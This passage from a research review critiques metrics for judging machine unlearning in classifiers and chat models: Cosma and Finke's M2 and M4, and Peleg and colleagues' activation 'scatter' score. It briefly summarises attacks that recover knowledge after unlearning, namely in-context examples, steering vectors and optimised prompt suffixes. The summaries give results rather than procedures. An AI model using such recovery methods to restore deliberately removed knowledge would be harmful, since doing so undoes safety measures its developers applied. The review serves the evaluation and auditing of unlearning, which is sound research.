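The result also depends on the main experiment's unusual training method, which computed every weight update from the whole dataset. With ordinary small batches, M2 became positive for three of the four methods and was indistinguishable from zero for NegGrad+. Some evidence remains that particular combinations, such as NegGrad+ with a 1% forget set, treat forgotten records differently from retraining.

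Even that difference may not be leftover memory, because the unlearning methods could have created part of it. Averaged over the datasets, all four methods moved the forgotten records further from the retrained model than they had been before unlearning.

### How well M4 follows M2

M4 tracks M2 poorly. Its average ranged from 0.506 to 0.538 across the 12 combinations, but was never significantly above 0.50. As the forget set grew from 1% to 10% of the data, the evidence from M2 became stronger, while M4 moved closer to 0.50. With small batches, M2 changed sign for most methods, while M4 barely changed.

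Differences between datasets account for 89% of the variance in M4, and within each dataset the retrained model scores about the same as the unlearned ones. On the breast cancer data, M4 was about 0.60, which would suggest memorisation if a retrained model scored 0.50. Cosma and Finke therefore present M4 as a diagnostic for one dataset at a time.

Cosma and Finke's most striking M4 result has no retrained model to check it against. They trained a ResNet-18 to classify gender from 4,324 photographs of 158 people, then chose forget sets made up of every photograph of certain people. Before any unlearning, M4 was 0.94 for the smallest forget set and 0.73 for the largest. They interpret these values as a sign that the model memorised individual identities.

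The definition of M4 makes that interpretation doubtful. All photographs of a forgotten person are in the forget set, so the closest retained photograph must show someone else, while a retained photograph can match another picture of the same person. If the network grouped photographs by identity, the forgotten people should score below 0.50. A high score could instead mean that the chosen faces were typical of their gender and had many close neighbours. Computing M4 for a network trained without those people would help distinguish these explanations.

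M4 is more convincing as a way to detect damage. On three image datasets with random forget sets, the original ResNet-18 scored between 0.49 and 0.51. Scores fell to between 0.03 and 0.16 after NegGrad+ and to between 0.11 and 0.37 after SCRUB. There is no obvious reason why retraining would leave a random sample of images so isolated from the rest.

### Invented subjects as a standard for ignorance

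Peleg and colleagues use a subject a model can't know as their standard. The unknown subject is TOFU's invented authors, and the known one is the Harry Potter books. They tested ten chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 2 to 14 billion weights, on 100 questions about the invented authors and 96 about Harry Potter. No model correctly answered any question about the invented authors. Accuracy on Harry Potter was only 4% to 32%, but that is enough to show that the models knew something about the books.

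For each question, the researchers wrote a second version with substitute names, such as Alex Ryden for Harry Potter and Crystal Academy for Hogwarts. They ran the model on both versions of the question and its answer, averaged each version's activations over all tokens at one layer, and subtracted the substitute-name average from the real-name average. This should cancel the shared wording and leave a vector for whatever the real names add.

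Their hypothesis is that the difference vectors for a known subject point in similar directions, while those for an unknown subject scatter. To measure this, they divide the questions into ten batches, average the difference vectors in each, and scale each average to length 1. The main scatter score is the mean squared distance between pairs of these ten directions:

$$\text{scatter}=\frac{1}{10\times 9}\sum_{a\ne b}\|\hat d_a-\hat d_b\|^2=2-2\bar c,$$

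where c̄ is the average cosine between two directions. The score is 0 if all ten agree and 2 if they are at right angles. For Llama-2-7B, it was 0.80 for Harry Potter and 1.54 for the invented authors, so the average cosines were 0.60 and 0.23.

At the layer that best separates the subjects, scatter was higher for the invented authors in all ten models, by 1.20 on average, or about 19 times the typical spread between models (Cohen's *d*). Part of this comes from choosing the layer that maximises the gap. When the researchers fixed the layer at 80% of the way through each model, *d* was 3.0. In a check of different batch sizes on nine models, *d* was only 0.74 with the same ten batches, which could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

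At one common layer, the average gap was about 0.61, but in Qwen2.5-14B the scores were almost the same, at 1.12 for Harry Potter and 1.15 for the invented authors, even though that model had answered the most Harry Potter questions correctly. Gemma-2B had answered the fewest and had the lowest scatter, 0.22. The score therefore can't be used to rank different models by how much they know.

A more serious problem is that the two sets of questions differ in more than familiarity. The Harry Potter questions share a small cast, so the same substitutions recur, and replacing "Harry Potter" with "Alex Ryden" should shift the activations in much the same direction each time, whether or not the model has seen the books. The TOFU questions are a random sample about 200 authors, most of whom would appear only once or twice, so the names being replaced vary much more. That alone would make the shifts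 more scattered. Star Wars, which the researchers also tested as a known subject, has a recurring cast too. Testing an invented novel with its own recurring cast, or questions about a hundred real authors, would separate the effect of familiarity from that of repeated names.

### Does scatter predict what comes back?

Peleg and colleagues next applied five methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, to three chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They used each method to try to make each model forget Harry Potter, Star Wars or Shakespeare, for a total of 45 combinations. They then tried to recover the knowledge in several ways. In the in-context test, they put five other questions and answers about the subject in the prompt before each test question.

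Higher scatter was associated with less in-context recovery (Spearman correlation −0.51). Scatter accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the rankings. The average gain from the examples was close to zero for every method and model, so the correlation mostly reflects how small differences were ranked.

Results differed for other attacks. The researchers also measured how widely the individual difference vectors spread, without averaging them in batches. More spread correlated with *more* recovery (0.48) when an attacker added a steering vector to the model's activations. A similar measure on the raw activations correlated (0.45) with recovery when an attacker added an optimised string of characters to the end of the prompt. Peleg and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that examples in a prompt work through one coherent direction, while the other attacks benefit from having many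 directions. For now, an auditor would have to know which attack to expect before deciding whether a spread-out representation is reassuring.

They also compared their scores with CKA between each unlearned model and its original. Scatter-type measures predicted in-context recovery and steering better than CKA did. CKA better predicted the success of the optimised strings, with a correlation of 0.37, so models that had stayed closer to the original tended to be easier to attack this way. The CKA comparison is weaker evidence because they had to train new copies of the unlearned models and match them with the old copies' attack results.

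### Is never having met a subject the same as having had it removed?

The first experiment in *The Geometry of Ignorance* compares known and invented subjects in models that have not undergone unlearning. The second compares unlearned models with one another. Using invented subjects as the standard for unlearning also assumes that a model treats a removed subject like one that was never in its training data.

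RMU gives a reason to doubt this, because it pushes the activations for every question about the forgotten subject towards the same random target. If it doesn't also push the activations for the versions with substitute names, every difference vector at that layer will contain the same large shift, and the scatter will be low. The model would appear to know the subject well, even if RMU had destroyed everything it knew. Gradient ascent could have the opposite effect, damaging the activations so irregularly that the model appears not to know a subject it still stores.

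The models also behave differently. A language model asked about an invented author usually produces a fluent guess, but the RMU models that Chen and colleagues studied produced strings of broken words about the forgotten subject. Activations that lead to such different text probably have different geometry.

Comparison with invented subjects may also be too strict a standard. A model retrained without the Harry Potter novels would still know the main characters from reviews and news stories, so complete ignorance is the right target only if the aim is to remove all knowledge of the subject.

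TOFU allows a direct test, because its retain-only model was never fine-tuned on the forgotten authors. Researchers could compute the scatter for those authors in both the retain-only model and an unlearned one, then repeat the calculation for newly invented authors that neither model has seen. If the scatter is similar for both groups of authors in the retain-only model but differs between them in the unlearned model, unlearning has left a trace that isn't present in a model that never saw the data.
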